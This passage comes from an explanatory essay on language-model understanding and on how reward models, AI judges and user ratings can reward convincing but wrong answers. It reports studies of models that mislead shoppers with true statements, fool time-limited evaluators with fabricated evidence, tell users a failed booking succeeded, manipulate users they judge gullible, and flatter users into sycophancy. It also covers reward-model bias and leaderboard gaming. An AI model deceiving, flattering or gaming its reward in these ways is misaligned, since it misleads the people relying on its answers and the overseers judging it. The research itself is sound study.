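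The model's answers to the multiple-choice questions remained much more accurate than its sales talk. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model was less confused about the truth than "uncommitted to reporting it". Those answers are also outputs, so "beliefs" may be too strong a word for them, but they show that the information was still available to the model. This counts against the argument that convincing text has no understanding behind it. The assistant could still read a product description well, but training had weakened the connection between what it read and what it told the shopper.

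The result comes from small models trained with a reward that did not depend on what happened after the sale. Liang and colleagues also counted four rhetorical habits, including *paltering*, which means using true statements to mislead. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shopping scenarios but by about 8% in a broader set of 2,400 scenarios with other kinds of assistant. An AI judge did the counting, and these figures are rough because human raters agreed little about what counts as bullshit.

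### Explaining a rule and failing to use it

The strongest experimental evidence that models can lack understanding comes from models that can explain a concept but can't apply it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) named this problem after the fake villages of Russian legend. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, then completed a poem in that scheme with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it said that the word didn't rhyme.

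Mancoridis and colleagues offer a theory of why exams work. A person could in principle misunderstand a concept in countless ways, but real people do so in only a few. A small set of questions is a *keystone* if, of all the interpretations people actually have, only the correct one leads to correct answers on every question. A few questions are then enough to show that a person understands the concept. If a language model can misinterpret the concept in ways that people don't, it may pass the same exam and still get the concept wrong, which the paper calls *potemkin understanding*.

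"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias, taking a correct definition as the initial sign that a model understood a concept. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write new ones that met certain constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. When a model had defined a concept correctly, its failure rate was 0.55 for classifying and 0.40 for both writing and editing.

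Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make a score of 1 equivalent to guessing. The models' score of 0.55 means they got about 28% of the answers wrong. This is better than chance, which suggests a partial and unreliable grasp rather than none.

In a second test, models judged their own examples. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is guessing, GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it was inconsistent about a third of the time. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.03.

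There are several objections to reading these results as proof that the models can define concepts without understanding them. No group of people took the tests for comparison, and the claim that anyone who can define a concept can also use it is an assumption. Plenty of pupils can recite a definition and then misapply it. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts wouldn't fail in the ways the models did, but they support this with selected examples. They also tried a stricter initial test, which required several correct classifications as well as the definition, but it predicted later success only slightly better. Some of the answers treated as correct are open to dispute, such as whether a post from an internet advice forum shows a particular psychological bias. Developers have since replaced all of the models tested, so the failure rates can't be applied to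 current ones. Even among the models tested, reasoning before answering didn't guarantee success. DeepSeek-R1, which does this, had a failure rate of 0.52 on the editing tasks, compared with 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't.

The study shows that a good explanation was weak evidence of competence in those models. A judge who read only their definitions would have thought the models had mastered nearly every concept.

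### When the judge can check

Understanding the subject may be the easiest way to convince some judges. Suppose a judge asks for the sum of two random ten-digit numbers and checks the result. A confident tone doesn't help, and there are about 10²⁰ possible questions, far too many for any model to memorise, so the only practical way to pass is to have a working method of addition. The same reasoning applies less neatly to other subjects. Optimisation pressure favours systems that can work out the answers when the questions are new and varied and the judge catches mistakes, but bluffing is easier when the judge can't check.

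Mathematics now offers the most striking examples. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems can write proofs that a computer checks step by step. The check doesn't depend on the proof's elegance or the author's confidence or reputation. In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem since the late 2000s. The result implies that, for yes-or-no questions about random data, a quantum computer can't manage with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer needs. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) reports that the company's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and that the proof passed Lean's check.

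Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, accepted its proof before he understood it. He explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) that he did so because the proof had a Lean certificate and human experts had read and understood it. He did not rely on how convincing he found the text. This was wise, since he had blogged in 2019 about an earlier attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

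An AI proof from the month before was correct but exasperated an expert, nearly the opposite of the Dr Fox lecture, which pleased its audience without any content. OpenAI had released a Lean-certified proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Aaronson quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years. Moshkovitz called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help" and said its citations were often irrelevant.

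Results with certificates also seem to be more reliable in practice. When Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis that November, in 17.4 million lines of Lean code, Aaronson observed in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed a retraction, while several without them had. Lean is still a program, and past bugs in its core have let people prove that 0 equals 1, but no one can exploit such a bug with good prose alone.

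A sceptic can reply that a certificate shows only that the proof is right, since a blind search could in principle find a valid proof without understanding it. But a long proof has far too many possible sequences of steps for a blind search to succeed. PSI's system also built on ideas from several lines of earlier work, and the Stanford researchers who read the proof said the system brought them together "in a rather magical way". If understanding a subject means being able to use it in new cases, this is a very clear example. Searle would still deny that the system understood the proof, as he would for any program.

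### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also look for understanding in a model's internal activity, which is harder to fake than an answer because nobody scores it for how convincing it is. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Much like the octopus, the model never saw a board or the rules, but it learned to suggest legal moves almost without error.

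The model might have done this by memorising which moves tend to follow which. To test this, Li and colleagues trained a *probe*, a small program for reading a particular piece of information from the model's internal activity. The probe identified whether each square was empty, black or white with an error rate below 2%. They then altered the activity so that it represented a different board, and the model's suggestions changed to moves that were legal on the altered board. The model was therefore using an internal picture of the board learned from text alone.

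Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used an intermediate reasoning step to answer one question but misdescribed how it had solved another. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with the one for California, the model answered Sacramento. When it added 36 and 59, one internal pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. The model got the right answer, but when asked how, it described the school method of adding the units and carrying the one.

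The model got the sum right using a real method of addition. Its explanation was fluent and plausible but didn't describe that method, so a reader who took the explanation as evidence of how the model adds would have been wrong.

### From "can" to "is"

BABEL and ELIZA show that text can please a judge without understanding behind it, at least if the judge is an automated grader or a person who isn't looking for faults. Whether a particular answer has understanding behind it is a separate question, and two sentences in the same reply may differ, as the sum and its explanation did.

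Evidence of a model's ability has to match the task. To test whether a model understands a concept, someone can ask it to apply the concept to cases that were not in its training data, as Mancoridis and colleagues did. In mathematics, Lean can check a model's formal proofs. For a subject with neither kind of check, such as advice on a tenancy dispute, a model's skill at proofs is some evidence of general ability, but it doesn't replace having a lawyer check a sample of the advice.

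Even good evidence that a system understands its subject may not be enough reason to trust its advice. Liang and colleagues' shopping assistant had the product information, but after training it mostly told shoppers what they wanted to hear. Someone who tested only its knowledge would have rated it well and then received bad advice.

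## Reward models and AI judges as stand-ins for the reader

During training, a reward model or an AI judge usually scores a language model's answers in place of a human reader. The score is a proxy for the reader's approval, which is itself a proxy for correctness. An answer can therefore score well because of a weakness in the reward model or judge that no human reader shares.

### Fitting a score to people's choices

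A reward model is usually a language model altered to output a single number, or score, instead of text. The Bradley–Terry formula turns two answers' scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first, and training makes the raters' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, $P$ is 73% and the penalty is 0.31. If it scores one point lower, $P$ is 27% and the penalty is 1.31. Only the difference between the two scores matters, so adding ten points to every score would not change $P$ or the penalty.

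The raters' cues affect the reward model through these differences in score. Suppose raters pick the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time. The best-fitting model then scores the longer answer higher by $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. If they pick the accurate one of two equally long answers 70% of the time, accuracy adds about 0.85. Suppose the model adds the two effects, and length adds another 0.41 each time the gap in length grows by the same amount. A wrong answer that is longer by three such gaps gains about 1.22, so it scores above a right one. The raters may never have seen a pair like that, and might have chosen the right answer if they had. The preference for length came from the raters, but the model added a further error by extrapolating from it.

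Reward models also make errors because their data are limited and noisy. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained one on WebGPT, a dataset of human judgements of long answers to open-ended questions. It predicted the preferred answer only 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

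Replacing the raters with an AI model doesn't necessarily remove the cues. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Google's Gemma compared answers guided by Anthropic's Claude constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices still gave sycophancy a positive weight.

### The over-optimisation curve

A proxy score nearly always rises when someone optimises it, but measuring the effect on the target takes a huge number of human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the human judges with a large reward model. This *gold* model had 6 billion parameters and came from work by Ouyang and colleagues. The team used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as the preferred one. They trained smaller *proxy* models, with between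 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score.

The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two simple curves fitted the gold score well. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in gold score is

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \quad\text{for best-of-}n, \qquad R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \ln d) \quad\text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

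The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the damage builds up.

The slope of the best-of-*n* curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 60,000 would lose about a third of the peak gain, and picking the best of about 24 million would lose all of it. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that distance.

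Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they could be optimised further before the gold score began to fall. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The KL penalty, the usual safeguard in RLHF, had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

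Independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score, because with such errors the score would have kept rising, as correctness did for the editor with 100 drafts. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, meaning that optimisation moved the answers away from the kind of text on which the proxy had learned to predict the gold score.

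The main limitation is that the gold score is the output of a model. If the gold model overrates confident nonsense, a rising gold score could mean worse answers. The experiment measures how well one reward model tracks another, but not the gap between what raters chose and what they wanted. The gold model and the proxies were also built on the same family of language models, so they may have shared some errors.

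*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits results from methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's judgements as the gold score. Wang and colleagues report that repeatedly retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

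Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the basic design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theoretical model, doubling the achievable gain means raising the number of comparisons to about the fourth power, for example from 1,000 to a trillion. Their gold score again comes from a model, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

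*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues of methods that use a flawed proxy to select among finished answers. Depending on the conditions, true quality may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

### A model trained to sound like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model only for style. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 16 kinds of yes-or-no legal question. The reward was a hand-written formula that counted case citations, legal jargon and words. They also recorded a true reward of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, but did not use it in training.

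During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. A separate test used 320 questions to compare the model before and after training.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Questions answered in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Share correct among those answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
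| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

The model mostly stopped giving an answer. The flat true reward hides this, because a model that never gives an answer scores close to zero, as does one that is right about as often as it is wrong. The figures in the table give a true reward of about +0.10 before training and +0.03 after.

The model may not have learned to be evasive. It had a limit of 256 tokens per reply and instructions to put the answer last. The formula rewarded more words than would fit, so the replies grew until they hit the limit, which may have cut off the answer. It is also unclear what happened to the model's legal ability, since the 65.7% rests on only about 35 answers. The study used a single training run, and accuracy was no better than a coin toss to begin with.

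Even so, the trained model's text would look more authoritative at a glance. One case name, "Boxx v. Long", appeared five times in a sample of 84 replies. It and every other case name the researchers extracted passed an automatic check that citations had a plausible form. Sahoo and Shenk's score for detecting empty lawyerly style also failed, because it depended almost entirely on length and so was close to its maximum for nearly every reply.

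### Length, confidence and agreement

A reward model fitted to human choices can end up largely rewarding length. Singhal and colleagues trained models on three sets of preferences and compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions. The rest of the WebGPT gain came from longer answers, whose average length rose from 100 tokens to 230.

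Singhal and colleagues then stopped using the reward model and rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the model trained on the full reward. The AI judges that made these comparisons may favour longer answers, but that can't fully explain the result. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the ones from length-only training. The researchers suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to lengthen its answers by adding description.

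The reward model trained on the WebGPT data learned little besides a preference for longer answers. When the data was balanced so that longer answers no longer won more often, the model's correlation with length fell from 0.72 to −0.13 and its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Reward models have improved since then, but in *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found biases in all five that they tested, including the top model in a standard ranking. To test for length bias, they padded correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 170 words to about 480. The oldest model favoured the padded versions. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove this bias, had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong solution above a wordy correct one.

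All five reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before a correct answer cut their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, they still tended to score the unhedged one higher. Hosking and colleagues found the same bias against caution in human raters.

To test for sycophancy, Fein and colleagues took questions that reward models got right and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the user's wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases. A simple adjustment to the models' internal activity reduced the biases for length and hedging, but it couldn't reduce agreement with mistaken users without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right.

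Correcting one bias can also increase the effect of another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting for length redirects the optimisation pressure, most likely towards sycophancy and expressions of confidence. A developer who checks only that answers have stopped getting longer would miss this shift.

### When another model does the grading

An AI judge's preferences can be poor evidence of quality, even if the judge draws on more knowledge than a hired rater has. *Style Outweighs Substance* compared the preferences of AI judges with more concrete measures of how well models behave and found no correlation.

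In one demonstration, a program that gave the same empty reply to every question got high marks from AI judges on popular benchmarks. A human reader would have rejected the reply at once. Researchers had designed it to fool the judge, so this was an attack rather than something a model arrived at by accident. Still, it shows that an AI judge can give a high score to an answer however bad it is.

Ordinary optimisation can produce milder versions of this problem. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* reports an experiment by Wahi in which software rewrote a model's prompt to raise its scores. After one change, the score for how well the model's stated reasons matched the expected ones rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The change led the model to copy the expected vocabulary but did not make it more precise at identifying defects.

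Some developers replace a general verdict with a rubric, a list of specific points to check. This makes the score more concrete, but a model can over-optimise it too. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical rubrics improved on a separate health test until about step 240, when it scored 31.2%. By step 600 its test score had fallen, while its proxy score kept rising to 72%. This may be partly because rubrics mostly reward an answer for including things. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and longer answers met more of them.

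### Chatbot Arena

Public votes seem to avoid these problems, since real people do the judging. The best-known vote-based leaderboard is Chatbot Arena, which began in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better answer. The organisers fit a Bradley–Terry model to the votes, estimating one strength for each language model instead of one score for each answer. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* shows that the organisers were still adding models in October 2026.

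A high place on the leaderboard is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to optimise for votes. In *Does style matter?* (2024), the leaderboard's organisers, LMSYS, tried to measure how much of a model's rank came from style. They added four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the differences between the two answers in length, headings, bold text and lists. Length mattered most by far, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 or less for the others. After the adjustment, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

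Controlling for length can also take away credit that a model deserves, since an answer may be longer because it explains its reasoning, as LMSYS acknowledges. Some models hardly moved in the table after the adjustment, and the version of GPT-4o at the top stayed there.

Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone and emoji in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of votes. Much of that gap probably reflects other differences between the models, because tone had a far smaller coefficient than length when the analysis accounted for all the factors together. Emoji had almost no effect. Two models known for their expressive style, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, dropped in the adjusted ranking.

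That version of Llama 4 had already caused an argument. When Meta released the Llama 4 models in April 2025, the Maverick model on the leaderboard was not the one people could download. The organisers, by then called LMArena, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, arranged to add the downloadable version and tightened their rules.

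Later that month, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued more generally that the leaderboard favoured large companies. Using data from 2 million contests, they found that Meta had privately tested 27 models in the run-up to Llama 4. A company that tests many versions and publishes only the best score is using best-of-*n* on the leaderboard. To show that luck alone could help, the team entered the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Many of the team worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

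LMArena disputes much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It points out that the two identical copies' margins of error overlap, and that any company may test as many versions as capacity allows. It also says the paper's simulated gain of about 100 points depends on a spread of scores that the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena puts the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes, and says it fades as new votes come in. It did promise to mark some scores as provisional until a model has collected 2,000 votes after release.

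The overlapping margins don't really resolve Singh and colleagues' complaint that a company can pick the luckier score. The copies' margins were about 20 points either way. With that much noise, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. That is well short of 100, and LMArena is right that fresh votes would remove that excess.

New votes can't remove an advantage that comes from appealing to voters, so a model customised for human preference, as the experimental Llama 4 was, could keep that kind of advantage. LMArena says any sizeable boost has to come from "substantial model improvements", which is true if improvement means winning more votes.

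## What training on human approval does to answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether training a model to please people also makes it more accurate, which Chatbot Arena's votes can't show. In the experiment, training made answers more convincing but no more correct. A later re-examination of the code casts doubt on how far that result applies to ordinary training.

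### Three minutes to judge an answer

Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In the reading task, each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens and two possible answers, and the model had to choose an answer and argue for it. Readers with no time limit had already determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct if it passed every test for that problem (34 on average).

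The team trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B for reading and DeepSeek-Coder-7B for programming, against three rewards. The reading task used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and the other on about 39,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. There were too few human judgements of programs to train a third, so the team based the programming reward on a pilot in which evaluators had usually checked a program with two or three simple tests. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

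People then judged answers the model gave before and after training, on 250 questions per task, without knowing which version had written them. On the reading task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes with the passage and the model's argument. On the programming task, 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgements. An answer counted as approved if the evaluator was more than 50% confident that it was correct.

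| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings. The last column is the *false-positive rate*, which the team calculated only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

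Nearly all the extra approval went to wrong answers. If correctness stays the same, each additional approval adds an evaluator error when the program is wrong and removes one when it is right. In the programming task, approvals and evaluator errors rose by almost exactly the same amount, so approvals of correct programs barely rose. By the same arithmetic, evaluators in the first reading setting approved fewer correct answers after training.

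Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more errors on the trained model, so a few gullible or lazy ones can't explain the result. Evaluators used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540). However, the programming test had only 10 evaluators, and its result barely reached statistical significance.

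The trained reading model was better at making fabricated evidence look relevant. In one argument it made up statistics about the economic benefits of open-access publishing, and the evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. It also argued consistently for one answer, while the original model sometimes argued for both. The trained programming model wrote denser code, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. One of its programs passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while the original model's more readable program passed 58.3%. The team also tried using a probe to detect faulty code. A similar probe had almost perfectly detected faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but this one did little better than guessing on these programs.

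As a check, Wen and colleagues trained the models again, rewarding only correct answers. Correctness improved, and the false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that flaws in the original rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But approval rose only slightly or fell, because the new reward did not encourage the reading model to explain its answers well.

### The story the reward model never saw

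Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the doubts in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They had planned to build on the experiment, and first reran the reading task with the Arena reward. As in the original, the reward rose and accuracy slipped. But each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

This may be because the code cut each story to 482 tokens, about a tenth of its average length, and gave the reward models no story at all. When Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories still settled the questions, it judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. So most of the time, the model was arguing without knowing the answer. The reward models didn't know it either, because they saw only the question, the two options and the model's argument.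 They could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

Readers of the original paper could easily have missed this. An appendix table leaves the story out of the reward model's inputs, but it also leaves it out of the language model's inputs, even though the code included a shortened version there.

Chandna and colleagues then made three changes. They gave both models the full story. They replaced Llama-2-7B, which can't take in texts that long, with Llama-3.1-8B. They rewrote the prompts to make the language model reason before answering and to instruct the reward model to look for evidence. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% before training to about 70% after it, the reward rose too, and the gaming disappeared.

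To see which change mattered, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but took the full story away again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the model needed the story to learn to answer correctly. But the gaming didn't come back, so the missing story can't fully explain the original result. The newer model or the new prompts must also have made a difference, but they didn't test these separately.

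Chandna and colleagues also defined gaming as a rise in reward together with a fall in accuracy. Wen and colleagues' claim is weaker, requiring only that answers become more convincing without becoming more accurate. A model whose accuracy stays at chance could still fit that claim, and it would take a human study to find out whether it does. Chandna and colleagues didn't run one, and they retested only one of the three settings. They found milder faults in the programming task, where the code cut off the descriptions of roughly a third of the problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense programs. They would be "somewhat surprised" if these faults explained most of the effect there.

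Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information deliberately. A reward model without the article imitates a real rater who has too little time to check a long one. They also pointed out that popular training software often truncates text. They had never prompted the model being trained to deceive people or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

The reply answers the charge that they set out to produce deception, but it doesn't make the set-up realistic. Their own evaluators could read the passage for three minutes, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The raters' lack of time also doesn't explain why the model being trained should lose most of the story.

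Wen and colleagues showed that a model trained against a reward that can't detect errors may also fool people who took no part in its training. This wasn't obvious, because the tricks that fool a reward model often look absurd to a person. Chandna and colleagues showed that in one setting the problem disappeared under more sensible conditions. Neither experiment shows that a well-run RLHF process makes answers more misleading. The programming result has held up best, but its reward came from two automatic tests, so it is better evidence about weak tests than about human approval.

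### Raters and users

Developers get approval ratings from both paid raters and users. A paid rater usually judges answers to somebody else's question, follows written instructions and has no personal stake in the answer. A user judges an answer to their own question, often within seconds, and may badly want a particular answer. Users' ratings are also free, which makes them attractive to companies.

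Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that a model normally has no information about the rater who will score its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But it may have a lot of information about a user, from the conversation so far or from stored notes on earlier ones, and can learn to treat different users differently.

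People may also be worse judges of answers to their own prompts. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture, but haven't tested, that someone whose question contains a mistake will often believe it and so prefer an answer that agrees with it. A separate rater is less likely to share the mistake. If they are right, Chatbot Arena has this weakness, because its voters write their own prompts.

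### Two users in a hundred

Williams and colleagues (including Carroll, a critic of the reading experiment) tested what happens when a developer trains a model on users' ratings and some users reward bad behaviour. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to respond more as it had in the best-rated conversations and less as it had in the worst-rated ones.

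In one setting, a simulated user asks the assistant to book a table or a ticket, and the booking system returns an error that only the assistant can see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error, and after training it often told them the booking had gone through. In other settings, the assistant learned to encourage drug use and to agree with users' political views, however extreme. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

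Users would probably not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so the team repeated the counselling setting with only 2% of users rewarding it. Each conversation began with notes about the user. The trained model behaved well with most people and harmfully with the 2%. In one comparison, a chef called Mateo wrote that he had shouted at his sous-chef and snapped at his wife. When the notes described Mateo as independent, the model suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family and told him to assert his dominance.

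Average scores can easily miss this. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users did no worse than the original. Someone who read 50 random conversations would also have a 36% chance of not seeing a single susceptible user.

The obvious remedies didn't work well. Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful counselling, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the test scores. Filtering out harmful conversations with another model helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the assistant from lying about successful bookings, but the assistant learned to talk people out of booking instead. For example, it told someone who wanted a film festival pass that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first.

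The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what training can do if some people reward harmful answers, but not how many real people would. The notes also made susceptible users easy to identify, although follow-up experiments in which half the users were susceptible suggest that subtler clues may be enough. Only the booking setting directly concerns accuracy, since a claim that a table is booked is either true or false. Users in that setting gave good ratings because they couldn't see the error, which could happen to anyone.

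### Why agreement earns a high score

In an early analysis of sycophancy in preference data, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2023) examined a public set of human comparisons from Anthropic. As Shapira and colleagues summarise it, they found that raters tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma's team also found that optimising against a model of such preferences sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement.

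It doesn't always do so, and Shapira and colleagues work out when it does. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that agree with it. To simplify their result, suppose every agreeing answer earns the reward $r_A$ and every correcting answer earns $r_C$. After RLHF with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the share of agreeing answers is $p'$, where

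$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{(r_A-r_C)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a model agrees with the user 20% of the time before training, agreeing earns half a point more than correcting them, and $\beta$ is 0.25. After training, it agrees 65% of the time. If correcting the user earns half a point more instead, it ends up agreeing only 3% of the time. Under the first reward, a model that starts out agreeing 1% of the time would rise to just 7%, so a model that almost always corrects the user is fairly safe even with a bad reward.

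Rewards vary among answers that agree with the user and among those that don't. Weak optimisation makes agreement more common if agreeing answers score higher on average, and less common if they score lower. Under strong optimisation, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can make agreement more common even if agreeing answers score lower on average.

Shapira and colleagues then measured the gap in public reward models. For each prompt in which the user made a wrong suggestion, they generated 64 answers that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. As the equation predicts, best-of-*n* selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

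So on most of the prompts, the truthful answer won more approval. This helps explain how RLHF could make Ouyang and colleagues' models more truthful overall, even if raters are biased towards agreement. Training can improve answers on average while making them worse on a minority of questions.

### Four days in April 2025

An update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of the problem in a product. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

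OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a longer account a few days later, it said the update had combined several changes, including a reward based on users' ratings, better use of the model's memory of users, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

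OpenAI also relied on user approval when it decided to release the update. Judging by the figures from a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, and the company's automated tests looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over such problems even when the user figures look good.

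The episode shows that a model can do well in a trial with real users and its maker may still decide to withdraw it within days. It is weaker evidence about accuracy, because OpenAI's account includes no figures for how often the model was right before and after the update. Several changes were also released together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

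### Sycophancy in newer models

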